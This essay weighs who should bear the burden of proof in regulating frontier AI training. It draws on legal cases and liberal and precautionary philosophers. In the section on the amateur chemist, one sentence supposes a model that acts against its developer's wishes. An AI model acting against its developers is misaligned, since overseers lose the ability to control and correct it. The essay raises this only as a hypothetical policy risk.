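# The Presumption of Liberty and the Demand That AI Developers Demonstrate Safety

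## What a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof is a rule that decides who loses if the evidence does not settle a question. Courts apply such rules openly, while regulators and legislatures often apply them without calling them burdens of proof. The dispute over artificial intelligence is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some people fear that such a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage. Others think this fear is overblown. If the evidence neither confirms nor dispels it, a government still has to either let the developer go ahead or stop it.

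Classical liberals, who take individual freedom as the starting point of politics, hold that whoever would restrict conduct must justify the restriction. This principle is the presumption of liberty. Advocates of precaution reply that the developer of a frontier model must first show that it is safe. The developer could do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Deciding between these positions involves several separate choices, and a courtroom is the easiest place to see how they differ.

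### A ship that sank in calm water

On 5 August 1978 the *Popi M*, an old and run-down cargo ship, was off the coast of Algeria in light winds, carrying bagged sugar from Rouen to Yemen. Just before eleven in the morning there was a loud noise, and sea water gushed into the engine room through a hole in the port side. By evening the ship had sunk in deep water. The owners claimed on their insurance, which covered loss by "perils of the sea".

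The trial judge heard evidence for twelve days. According to the legal database Casemine, he thought he had to choose between a collision with a submarine and ordinary wear and tear. He had seven reasons for thinking the submarine extremely improbable, but he believed he had ruled out wear and tear, so he chose the submarine and found for the owners. The Court of Appeal agreed. In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reversed the decision. Lord Brandon of Oakbrook said the judge had overlooked a third option, which was to find that the evidence left him in doubt about what made the hole. Since the owners had to prove their case, they would then lose. The insurers could suggest another cause, but the House of Lords stressed that they had no duty to prove it or anything else.

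Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case, that a court must find either that a disputed fact happened or that it did not. The only values are 0 and 1, and "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened". If the judge remains in doubt, the burden of proof determines which finding the court makes.

Judges seldom need the burden of proof to decide a case. Lord Sumption (2018), in an appeal about damaged cargo, remarked that courts "very rarely decide issues of fact on the burden of proof", because the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight. Driscoll (2005), in *Advisory on Schaffer v. Weast*, similarly told school officials in Massachusetts that the burden matters when the evidence is perfectly balanced, which is rare. There are two reasons to doubt that the burden would matter so rarely in regulating frontier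 models. First, courts mostly ask about past events, often ones with witnesses, while a regulator of frontier models asks about future events that may have no precedent. Second, the standard of proof can make the burden decisive even when the evidence is far from evenly balanced.

### Presumptions as defaults

A burden of proof works through a presumption, which is a default that stands until someone displaces it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed the idea in "On Presumption" (1983). *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) gives her formula as pres(P, Q), where P is the fact that raises the presumption and Q is the fact presumed. Under the accompanying rule, a person who knows that P holds is to proceed as if Q were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that Q is false. If P is "this person stands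 accused", then Q is "this person is innocent". If P is "a company wants to train a frontier model", a liberal takes Q to be "the company may train it", while an advocate of precaution takes Q to be "the model is not yet safe enough to train".

The words "proceed as if" matter because the rule governs action, not belief. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey 2025) likewise treats legal presumptions as practical instructions for how to proceed until someone meets an evidentiary burden. Herbert Packer, a legal scholar quoted in *Civility and the Burden of Proof* (Nance 1994), observed that officials can presume a suspect innocent while knowing that most people who reach that stage turn out to be guilty. Similarly, a legislator can adopt the presumption of liberty without thinking frontier models are probably safe, or demand a demonstration of safety without thinking they are probably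 dangerous. A good record among past models therefore does not by itself refute the demand, nor does an alarming forecast by itself refute the presumption.

Such defaults can change outcomes on a large scale without any change to the written law. In *The Power of Presumptions*, the law professor Randy Barnett (1994) recounts how the United States Supreme Court began in the 1930s to presume that facts existed to support ordinary economic legislation, which left challengers to disprove them. By 1993 the Court required challengers to refute "every conceivable basis" for a law, which one justice thought nearly impossible. Barnett wants courts to presume in favour of liberty, but the sequence he describes does not depend on that preference. He also quotes the legal theorist Richard Gaskins, who argued that the balanced language of statutes conceals how legislatures favour particular outcomes by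 allocating burdens in advance.

### Producing evidence, persuading, and how sure is sure

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. *Persuasion and Production* (2011), a guide to administrative law, defines the burden of production as the duty to introduce enough evidence for the fact-finder to have something to decide, and the burden of persuasion as the duty to convince the fact-finder. A party that fails to meet the burden of production can lose before anyone weighs the evidence. The owners of the *Popi M* carried both burdens, and they produced plenty of evidence but failed to meet the burden of persuasion. Nance notes that in a civil trial the burden of production can pass from one side to the other as the evidence comes in, whereas the burden of persuasion moves only in unusual cases.

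Different parties can carry the two burdens. *Schaffer v. Weast*, the 2005 case behind Driscoll's advice, concerned hearings over the education of children with disabilities. The Supreme Court ruled that whoever brings the appeal, often a parent, must persuade the hearing officer. The Court addressed the worry that the school district holds the information and expertise by pointing out, in Driscoll's summary, that the law already gives parents a right to see the records, obtain an independent evaluation and learn the district's reasons and test results before the hearing. The school therefore has to hand over much of the evidence even when the parent has to persuade. An AI developer is in a similar position to the school. It has the training records, the test results and the staff who understand them, and a government that had to prove danger without access to any of these would have to rely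 on what it could learn from outside the company.

The standard of proof is a separate matter and sets how sure the judge must be. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) set out the three standards that American law uses. In an ordinary civil suit over money, the claim need only be more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all the risk of error. The intermediate standard is "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts have required for allegations of fraud and for deportation.

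In *Addington*, the Court decided which of the three standards of proof Texas had to meet before it could confine a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. It chose the middle one. It rejected "more likely than not" as too weak, because the possible injury to the individual was much greater than any possible harm to the state. It also rejected "beyond a reasonable doubt", in part because Burger questioned whether a state could ever prove to that degree that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, given the uncertainty of psychiatric diagnosis.

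That last point also applies to AI, where people must predict dangerous behaviour from imperfect tests. If nobody can meet the standard of proof, the party with the burden always loses. Requiring developers to prove a frontier model safe beyond a reasonable doubt could then amount to a ban, while requiring the state to prove it dangerous by the same standard could amount to a general permission. But Burger also cautioned that no direct studies showed how jurors understood the three formulas, and that their real effect on decisions might be unknowable.

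### Two ways to be wrong

Any authority that decides under uncertainty will sometimes restrict conduct that would have been safe and sometimes permit conduct that turns out to be harmful. In *Addington*, the corresponding errors were confining a man who posed no danger and releasing one who did.

The standard of proof reflects how bad each error is relative to the other. Nance cites a 1968 article by John Kaplan as an early formal statement of this idea. Let *p* be the probability, in the judge's view, that a model is dangerous, *R* the harm from a wrongful restriction and *W* the harm from a wrongful permission. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *R* if the model is restricted and *p* × *W* if it is permitted. Restriction therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *W*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil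 standard. If a wrongful permission is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to one tenth, and if a wrongful restriction is nine times as bad, it rises to nine tenths. This assumes that someone can put figures on *p*, *R* and *W*, which is a large assumption for catastrophic risk.

The same arithmetic shows when the burden matters. Suppose, for illustration, that "clear and convincing" means 75% sure. If the state must prove danger to that standard, it can stop only models with a *p* of at least 0.75. If the developer must prove safety to that standard, only models with a *p* of 0.25 or less go ahead. For any model in between, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden. When the standard is "more likely than not", the burden matters only if *p* is exactly 0.5, the perfect tie in Driscoll's advice.

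Even under the civil standard, both sides can fail to prove their claims if one claim is not simply the denial of the other. The trial judge in the *Popi M* thought it extremely improbable that a submarine had sunk the ship, and all but impossible that wear and tear had. On those findings, whichever side had to prove its own explanation would have lost.

Nance argues that a mistaken finding against a defendant does a moral wrong as well as a material one, because it declares that someone breached a serious duty, while a mistaken finding for the defendant usually condemns nobody. He takes this to explain why the accuser bears the burden of proof even in civil suits where only money changes hands. The argument fits an AI developer accused of recklessness, but it fits poorly when a developer applies for a licence, because a refusal delays the company and costs it money without convicting it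 of anything.

### Five questions inside one

Saying that "the burden should be on the developer" establishes who must show something, but leaves open what they must show, to what standard, and to whom, as well as what is allowed in the meantime.

The claim someone must prove is easy to confuse with the standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be that the claim is true. "Safe" might mean that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the chance of one is below some figure, or that the model adds little to the danger from models already in use. A developer might be able to show beyond reasonable doubt that its model adds little to existing danger, yet have no hope of showing that it could never do harm. The judge could be a court, a government agency, an outside auditor or the company's own board, though the board would have an obvious interest in the answer.

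Who carries the burden often depends on what is allowed until the question is decided. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, whom Nance also quotes, pointed out that outside pure logic, the penalty for failing to prove something is that the person you want to act does not. Under prior approval, conduct is forbidden until an authority permits it, so the developer needs approval. Where conduct is free until someone stops it, the state needs an order to stop it. Under liability after harm, conduct is free but whoever causes harm must pay for it, so the injured person needs a judgment to collect. The maxim that the party seeking relief must prove its case, which the Supreme Court applied in *Schaffer*, therefore cannot settle the dispute over AI, because the choice among these rules determines who is seeking relief.

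Two imaginary countries show how far people can part company after agreeing that the developer must show something.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | The developer | The developer |
| What? | The results of prescribed safety tests; the state must then prove the model dangerous | That the model is acceptably safe |
| To what standard? | The results must be complete; danger must be more likely than not | Reasonable grounds, a standard weaker than "more likely than not" |
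| To whom? | An agency receives the results; a court rules on danger | A licensing agency |
| What may happen in the meantime? | Training and release go ahead | Nothing goes ahead without approval |

In Country A the developer has a burden of production and the state has the burden of persuasion. In Country B the developer has both. B is stricter on timing, since a dangerous model in A can run until a court stops it, but B may be laxer on the final decision. Suppose B's "reasonable grounds" standard requires only 30% confidence that the model is safe. B would then approve a model with a 60% chance of being dangerous, while in A the state could have it stopped. Few legislators would choose such a low threshold on purpose, but a vague standard can have the same effect if the agency applying it accepts weak evidence.

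### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

Each of these rules also has to apply at some stage of a model's development or use. At the planning stage, the developer decides how large a model to train and secures the computing power. There is no model to test yet, so any evidence consists of forecasts, mainly from smaller or earlier models. During training, computers adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer can test intermediate versions. Staff then use the model for the developer's own programming and research, often before the public hears of it. The developer can then release the model through a service, where outsiders send requests to a model that stays on computers under the developer's control. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights goes further, because anyone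 who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Evidence about the model improves from one stage to the next, but a rule that applies later, when the evidence is better, also allows more to happen first, and a rule that applies only at release never covers a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

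## The presumption of liberty and its critics

In 1689 John Locke described people as naturally free to act as they think fit "without asking leave" of anyone. Most liberals since then have accepted that starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996), last revised in February 2026, names John Stuart Mill, Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls among the philosophers who place the burden on whoever would restrict freedom. But they do not all protect the same conduct, and some demand much more than others from whoever would restrict it.

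### From Mill to Barnett

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill treated the presumption as a rule that everyone already accepted in practical matters, with the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". He complained that people dropped the rule when the liberty in question was women's. They expected him to answer every argument ever made for the subordination of women, to imagine any others that might be made, and to "prove a negative" as well.

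Mill had applied the rule to government two decades earlier, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He held that even where conduct affects other people, the onus "always lies on the defenders of legal prohibitions", and that a "merely constructive or presumptive injury" does not justify interference. He put rules requiring prior government authorisation in the same class as outright bans, so on his view they also need a strong case. He thought government advice and information need much less justification, because they leave people free to do as they like.

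In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied to Mill that a presumption of injury can justify coercion if it is strong enough to outweigh the harm that coercion does. The disagreement matters for AI because the catastrophes people fear have not happened. A government that followed Mill's wording strictly would find it hard to act on a forecast, while one that followed Sidgwick would weigh the forecast against the harm that acting on it would do.

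In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg held that legislators should, other things being equal, leave citizens free rather than impose a duty on them. Read literally, this presumption is only a tie-breaker, although Feinberg added that coercion always needs some special justification.

Rawls divided liberties into two classes. Basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, may be restricted only for the sake of other basic liberties. The rest, which include freedom of contract and some property rights, have weaker protection. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, point out that Rawls spoke of a "general presumption" for these lesser liberties but required only "good and sufficient reasons" to override them.

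The philosopher Gerald Gaus based a political theory on the presumption. He held that citizens have no standing duty to justify their actions to the state, but that the state acts unjustly if it coerces them without justification. As a public reason liberal, he thought a law was legitimate only if every reasonable citizen had sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. This places a heavy burden on the state, because a single reasonable objector can make a law illegitimate.

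Barnett's version of the presumption of liberty is meant for judges. It began as a way to apply the Ninth Amendment, under which the listing of some rights in the US Constitution does not deny others "retained by the people". Barnett would have judges protect every "rightful" exercise of liberty the way they now protect free speech, and make the government show that any restriction is necessary and proper. Conduct that violates other people's rights is not rightful, so a judge would first have to decide, without help from the presumption, whether training a possibly dangerous model violates anyone's rights.

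### The man splitting pebbles

In *A Theory of Freedom* (1988), Benn imagined a man called Alan splitting one pebble with another on a public beach. Betty may ask what he is doing, but he does not have to tell her, and it would be odd for her to demand that he justify himself. If Betty handcuffs him or takes away every pebble within reach, however, Alan can demand a justification from her. She cannot reply that he never justified splitting pebbles, because he had done nothing to interfere with her.

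Gaus relied on this story repeatedly. As an argument it runs roughly as follows.

1. Alan needs no justification for splitting pebbles.
2. Betty needs a justification for stopping him.
3. The relevant difference between them is that she interferes with someone and he does not.
4. So interference in general needs a justification, and acting freely does not.

Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reject generalizing from the beach story to interference in general. They argue that liberty is the only moral concern in the story, so at best it establishes the trivial point that any concern enjoys a presumption once we stipulate that no other concern is relevant.

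The same kind of argument seems to work for other values. Suppose two strangers find a cake that neither of them baked, and one takes three quarters of it. We would naturally ask that person for a reason, but not someone who proposed halves. Many egalitarians treat equal shares as the default and think departures from it need a justification. In *The Presumption of Equality*, Stark (2017) finds the existing presumption arguments for that view unsound. If the beach example supports a presumption of liberty and the cake example supports a presumption of equality, a legislator can't use either example to decide which presumption to start from when a policy involves both values.

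Jason Brennan had earlier endorsed the presumption. In a 2016 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that "day-to-day morality is libertarian" and that all laws are unjustified until someone shows otherwise. This does not strictly contradict the later paper, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but that paper's reference to an "alleged" presumption suggests that he changed his mind.

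Gaus also wanted evidence that other people share the intuition. In experiments published in 2017, he and the philosopher Shaun Nichols had volunteers learn some rules and then judge an act that none of the rules mentioned. Volunteers who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that the act was allowed, while those who had learned permissions tended to infer that it was forbidden. Brennan and Freiman deny that the results show anything like a uniform or universal intuition in favour of liberty. The pattern partly supports them, because the volunteers' default changed with the kind of rule they had learned.

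Even if Benn's story is convincing, it takes for granted that Alan is obviously hurting nobody. If chips of stone were flying at Betty's face, she could reasonably ask him to justify himself, and Alan could not so easily describe her as the one who interfered first. The dispute over frontier models is about whether the developer is minding its own business or already exposing others to danger.

### De Jasay's argument from logic

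The economist Anthony de Jasay thought liberalism should not rest on the love of liberty, because people also love security and equality and will trade liberty away for them. In *Liberalism, Loose or Strict*, de Jasay (2005) tried to derive the presumption of liberty from logic alone.

1. There is no end to the reasons someone might give for thinking an act harmful.
2. The person who wants to act can refute these reasons one at a time, but can never show that none are left.
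3. So nobody can prove that an act is harmless.
4. An objector who names a specific harm can prove the charge, if it is true.
5. It is nonsensical to give the burden of proof to the party who cannot discharge it.
6. So the burden belongs to the objector.

This theory generalizes Mill's complaint about having to imagine every possible counter-argument, and it remains popular. Meany (2026), in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares demanding proof of harmlessness to demanding proof that the Easter Bunny does not exist. Sheldon Richman, in FEE's *Liberty and Political Obedience* (2007), used de Jasay's argument to criticize the precautionary principle, which Richman took to forbid everything until someone proves it "100 percent safe".

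The argument succeeds against a demand for proof that an activity will never cause any conceivable harm, since no one could prove that even of knitting. But few regulators ask for such proof. A developer might instead have to show that its model cannot help a novice make a particular weapon. That claim may be very hard to test, but it is open to a limited number of objections.

The fourth step also has a problem when the harm lies in the future. A prosecutor can prove that a theft took place, but no one can prove in the same way that a model will cause a disaster, short of waiting for it to happen. De Jasay's encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* avoids this difficulty by allowing that "enough probability" of significant harm to someone may be sufficient cause for restriction. This concession is sensible, but it removes most of the asymmetry. If the objector has to prove that the chance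 of harm is above some level, the person who wants to act has to prove only that it is below that level, and the same evidence bears on both claims. Some of the asymmetry survives, because harms that nobody has thought of also add to the total probability and the person who wants to act cannot test for them, although the objector cannot test for them either.

In *Permission, Prohibition, Presumption*, de Jasay (2003) himself noticed a different weakness. He imagined a society whose rules list what people may do. Jacqueline wants to do something that is not on the list, and Digby objects. Digby can never refute all of the endless reasons she might give for adding her act to the list, but she can prove her case with one good reason, so the burden of proof falls on her. The same logic puts the burden on Digby in a society whose rules list what people may not do, a symmetry de Jasay called "almost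 awesome".

De Jasay broke the tie with an argument about baselines. A system of prohibitions starts with no act forbidden and then forbids some. A system of permissions has to start with every act forbidden, which means that somebody must have forbidden them all, and no such universal prohibition exists. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to forbid everything by default, but it has no force against a legislature that forbids one class of acts, as legislatures have done with selling new medicines. Within that class the prohibition exists, and de Jasay's own reasoning then puts the burden on whoever wants an exception. His argument therefore leaves open whether a legislature may put frontier training in such a class, and at most obliges it to give a reason for doing so.

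### Trial and error

F. A. Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no central authority can collect the knowledge on which an economy depends, because much of it consists of facts about particular times and places that only the people there know. Mill had similarly argued in the *Principles* that a government might be wiser than any one citizen and still know less than all of them together, and that when it takes over a task, it replaces the many methods people would have tried with one.

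Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, developed this line of thought into a rule he calls permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models. He applied it to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He argues that nobody knows in advance how a technology will succeed or fail, and that people find out by trying. A regulator that demands proof beforehand will therefore block many good ideas, because the proof could only have come from trying them. It will also miss harms that nobody predicted. People who are free to try will make mistakes, notice them and improve their designs. He concludes that the law should usually let them go ahead and deal with harm through the courts, product recalls and consumer protection.

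Thierer adds that rules are slow to change as people learn more. He cites a 2017 survey in which the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. The figure gives his claim some support, although some of those rules may have needed no change.

The presumption of liberty depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Thierer quotes Wilbur Wright's remark that anyone who wants perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. But the Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, and other people could learn from a crash. When a disaster kills many people or cannot be reversed, the lesson comes only after great harm, and that harm falls on people who did not run the experiment.

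Thierer accepts this for some technologies. He would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify and that nuclear and chemical technologies need limits too, but that the great majority of AI systems are nothing like a hand grenade. It is unclear how his list applies to a frontier model. A model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe might qualify if any one item is enough, but would not if the harm must also be highly probable. Thierer does say critics must prove their case with proper risk analysis. He was writing in May 2022, when general-purpose models were far weaker, and the failures he had in mind were mostly ordinary faults that designers fix as they go.

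The argument is strongest against a demand for proof before anyone tries anything. It is much weaker against a requirement to start small, since a developer that privately tests an intermediate version of a model is also learning by trial and error. A rule that allowed small trials and restricted large ones would sacrifice some learning, but perhaps not much.

### Other places to start

Powers and colleagues, who work on the ethics of public health, reject the general presumption of liberty. They read Mill as sorting liberties into three groups. Freedom of conscience and a few others are immune from interference. Some other liberties have a presumption in their favor, but other people's interests can override it. Ordinary marketplace choices have no such presumption. They argue that Mill sorted liberties this way because he cared about people's control over the overall course of their lives,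 which most commercial regulation barely affects. They quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said he had no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue, so the government needs only an ordinary justification to make the street one-way.

The difference between needing a justification and facing a presumption is the standard of proof. Powers and colleagues compare Rawls's "good and sufficient reasons" to the ordinary civil standard, under which the burden of proof matters only in an exact tie. So on their view a state that wants to regulate a business needs better reasons than the business has for being left alone, whereas under a strong presumption of liberty it would need much better ones.

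De Jasay answered this kind of criticism by arguing that ranking liberties requires giving somebody the power to rank them. He compared objecting that the presumption protects trivial freedoms to objecting that an umbrella keeps the rain off unimportant people. Meany agrees, and wants the freedom to sell fidget spinners to start with the same protection as the freedom to write a scholarly book. The worry about power is reasonable, but de Jasay's own rule also gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what counts as "enough probability" and "significant" harm.

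In "The Presumption of Freedom" (1983), the legal philosopher Douglas Husak doubted that freedom deserves a presumption in its favour regardless of what it is freedom to do. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he argued that punishment needs special justification, because imprisoning and publicly condemning someone is grave even if the liberty at stake was trivial. If he is right, a law that sends researchers to prison for an unlicensed training run needs a much stronger defence than one that withholds a licence from their employer, though both prevent the same run.

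Liberty Fund's *Finding Fault with the Default Theory* uses Thomas Hobbes, who put peace first, to challenge the idea that liberty must be the starting point. For Hobbes, obedience to the law is the default, and subjects are free where the law sets no rule. The essay adds that people cannot treat liberty as the default until they agree on what counts as curtailing it, and that they do not agree. This is a real difficulty with risk, because a developer can say that a licensing law interferes with its liberty, while a member of the public can say that the developer interferes with hers by exposing her to danger without her consent.

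Hobbes is closer to the liberals than he first appears, though. If no law addresses frontier training, a Hobbesian and a liberal both conclude that a company may go ahead. They disagree about what a government must show before it regulates. Hobbes thinks the sovereign may do whatever keeps the peace and owes its subjects no proof, while a liberal expects the government to justify its rules. Few participants in the debate over AI would accept Hobbes's answer, and those who want licensing generally offer reasons for it, which already concedes something to the liberals.

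Another essay in the same series (Liberty Fund, 2018) lists four limitations of the liberty principle: it has exceptions, it doesn't answer some questions, its distinctions are unclear in borderline cases, and it lacks a foundational justification. Most working maxims have similar defects and are still useful. But a maxim of this kind is only a starting point, and people should depart from it when they have a good enough reason.

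### Companies

All of these philosophers were thinking mainly of individuals, but most developers of frontier models are large companies. De Jasay readily extended the presumption to companies. Writing for Econlib about legal limits on bankers' bonuses, he argued that a company's contract with its executives is a matter for its owners, and that outsiders who dictate the terms violate the presumption of freedom. But unlike the parties to an employment contract, a company's neighbours have not agreed to the risks it takes.

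Classical liberals have always counted owning property and starting businesses among the central freedoms. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century also supported professional licensing and health, safety and fire regulations. They evidently thought the state could meet its burden of justifying limits on freedom fairly often.

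Powers and colleagues would give a company no presumption of liberty for ordinary commercial decisions, since a company has no life of its own to direct. But its employees do, and a researcher might regard building AI as her life's work. Powers and colleagues accept that regulation can affect a person's plan of life, and that it needs more scrutiny when it does.

They are right that Mill did not rest free trade on the principle of individual liberty, but they leave out his argument in the *Principles* that anyone who recommends government interference must make out "a strong case" for it "in every instance". His reasons were practical. Each new function adds to the government's power and workload, and people generally understand their own business better than officials do and care about it more.

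Only some of these reasons apply to AI developers. A developer understands its model better than an official would. An agency that decided who may build the most capable AI would also hold a great deal of power, which Mill thought dangerous even in a democracy. But there is no reason to expect a developer to care more than the government about harm to strangers. Shareholders also have the legal privilege of limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. So Mill's case for leaving businesses alone is strong when a bad decision hurts the business itself, but considerably weaker when it hurts everyone else.

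### Risk to strangers

Defenders of the presumption usually accept that danger to others can defeat it. Samizdata (2014) quotes the view that no one should have to beg permission to bake a cake, but that neighbours would have good reason to forbid baking that threw off enough sparks to burn down their homes. Most sparks go out harmlessly, however, and the example doesn't specify how many are enough.

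The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk. He believed that individuals have rights that nobody may violate. But almost everything people do carries some chance of violating someone's rights, and a ban on all such acts would rule out driving a car. Nozick saw that a belief in rights is hard to reconcile with banning only those acts whose expected harm, the probability of harm times its size, exceeds a set limit. Stealing a pin violates its owner's rights even though the expected harm is tiny, so a limit low enough to forbid the theft would also forbid many ordinary risks.

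He next considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt, but he found this liability after harm inadequate for some acts. People who know that an act may injure them live in fear of it, and those who escape injury receive nothing for the fear. No one can compensate the dead, either. A community may therefore prohibit some risky acts outright.

But prohibition also harms people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example was an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. This driver might never have had an accident, and the ban is a serious handicap in a society built around cars. Nozick suggested that those who impose such a ban for their own safety must compensate the person for the disadvantage. He limited this requirement to bans on activities that are common and important in people's lives. The requirement does not cover someone who plays Russian roulette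 on strangers without their consent, or the owner of an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process.

A frontier training run looks more like the manufacturing process than like driving. Only a few companies do one, and a person can live a full life without it. Under Nozick's principle, a government that prohibited a run because of the danger would probably owe the developer no compensation. It would still need to show that the danger was serious enough to justify the ban, and the chapter gives no formula for that.

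### A hobby, a laboratory and a training run

Easy cases such as knitting at home do little to show which theory is right. No one can name a specific harm that knitting does to others, so the state cannot make even a weak case for stopping it. Powers and colleagues would reach the same result without a presumption of liberty, because they too think that a restriction needs a justification, and here there is none.

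Suppose instead that an amateur chemist makes nitroglycerine in a terraced house. The chemist may be careful and never have an accident. But nitroglycerine is unstable, people have died making it, and a family lives next door. The state can establish these facts before anything explodes. That satisfies de Jasay's condition of "enough probability", and Barnett could say that the chemist is not exercising a rightful liberty. Nozick's principle would require little or no compensation for the chemist, since making explosives at home is neither common nor important in most people's lives.

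The state has to show that making explosives in houses is dangerous enough in general, not that this particular chemist will blow up the house. Once it has done so, it can require a licence, and an applicant must then prove that the workshop is isolated and properly equipped. The two burdens are compatible because the state has to justify the law before the chemist has to prove anything under it. A believer in the presumption of liberty can therefore support prior approval for a class of conduct, provided the state has first shown that the class is dangerous enough.

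It is much less certain that the state can make that case for frontier training. Like the chemist, the developer exposes strangers to a risk they did not choose. But the state can estimate the danger of explosives from a long record of accidents, whereas no training run has yet caused a catastrophe. The state would need to describe a specific way that training could lead to disaster, such as by producing a model that helps someone build a weapon or acts against its developer's wishes, and offer evidence that this could happen. Tests on earlier models and on unfinished versions of the new one can supply some of that evidence, and the developer holds most of it.

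This gives a liberal a reason to accept a burden of production on the developer while leaving the burden of persuasion with the state. The developer's burden is in tension with Gaus's view that citizens have no standing duty to account for themselves, and Mill counted both orders to do something and bans as interference. A reporting duty therefore needs its own justification. But Meany's rule that "the more severe the interference, the stronger the justification" suggests that this justification can be weaker than the one for a ban, because the developer can report its test results and continue training.

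The state would also have to explain why it is stopping training rather than a later step. If the only danger comes from what outsiders could do with a released model, a ban on training forbids a step that has not yet hurt anyone, and Mill might well have called the injury "constructive". The case for acting early is stronger if the danger begins before release, because thieves could steal the weights or the model could do damage while the developer's own staff are using it.

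Even with all that evidence, two people who accept de Jasay's concession could disagree about whether to stop the run. One might think a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is "enough probability", while the other might require one in ten. De Jasay gave no figure, and none follows from his argument from logic.

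## The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Advocates of precaution want the state to act before scientists have established that an activity does harm, so, like de Jasay, they have to decide how much evidence is enough. Their main argument comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

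The precautionary principle began in West Germany in the 1970s as a response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of it, which differ greatly in what they require.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ...". This is a rule about the standard of proof, because it bars governments from waiting for certainty. It doesn't assign the burden of proof, so a state could follow it and still accept that it must justify every restriction. A liberal who sided with Sidgwick against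 Mill would therefore have little objection to it.

The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle is the Wingspread Statement, which thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed at a conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. It applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It calls for precautions even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects, and it puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Kaivanto points out that, unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not mention cost and also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

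The Wingspread Statement does not specify the standard of proof. The law professor Cass Sunstein observed in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a United States Senate subcommittee that governments should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this demands complete certainty, which is more than a criminal court requires. Sheldon Richman's complaint that precaution forbids everything until someone proves it "100 percent safe" is a fair criticism of Blackwelder's version. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view a common misconception about reversing the burden, which usually means that the proponent must prove safety up to some threshold.

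Sunstein accepted the weak version. He called it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, objected that someone who takes no precautions still complies with the Rio wording, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could therefore comply with the Rio Declaration and take no precautions on frontier AI, for example by arguing that every available measure costs too much.

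### A threat, a level of evidence and a response

In "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all versions of the principle have the same structure. As Turner and Hartzell summarize it, each version specifies a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about whether an activity causes that damage, and a remedy that follows when both conditions are met. Changing any of the three parts produces a different principle.

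| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response | Who has the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures | No one in particular |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Unspecified precautions | The proponent |
| Blackwelder | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prohibition until evidence rules the damage out | The proponent |

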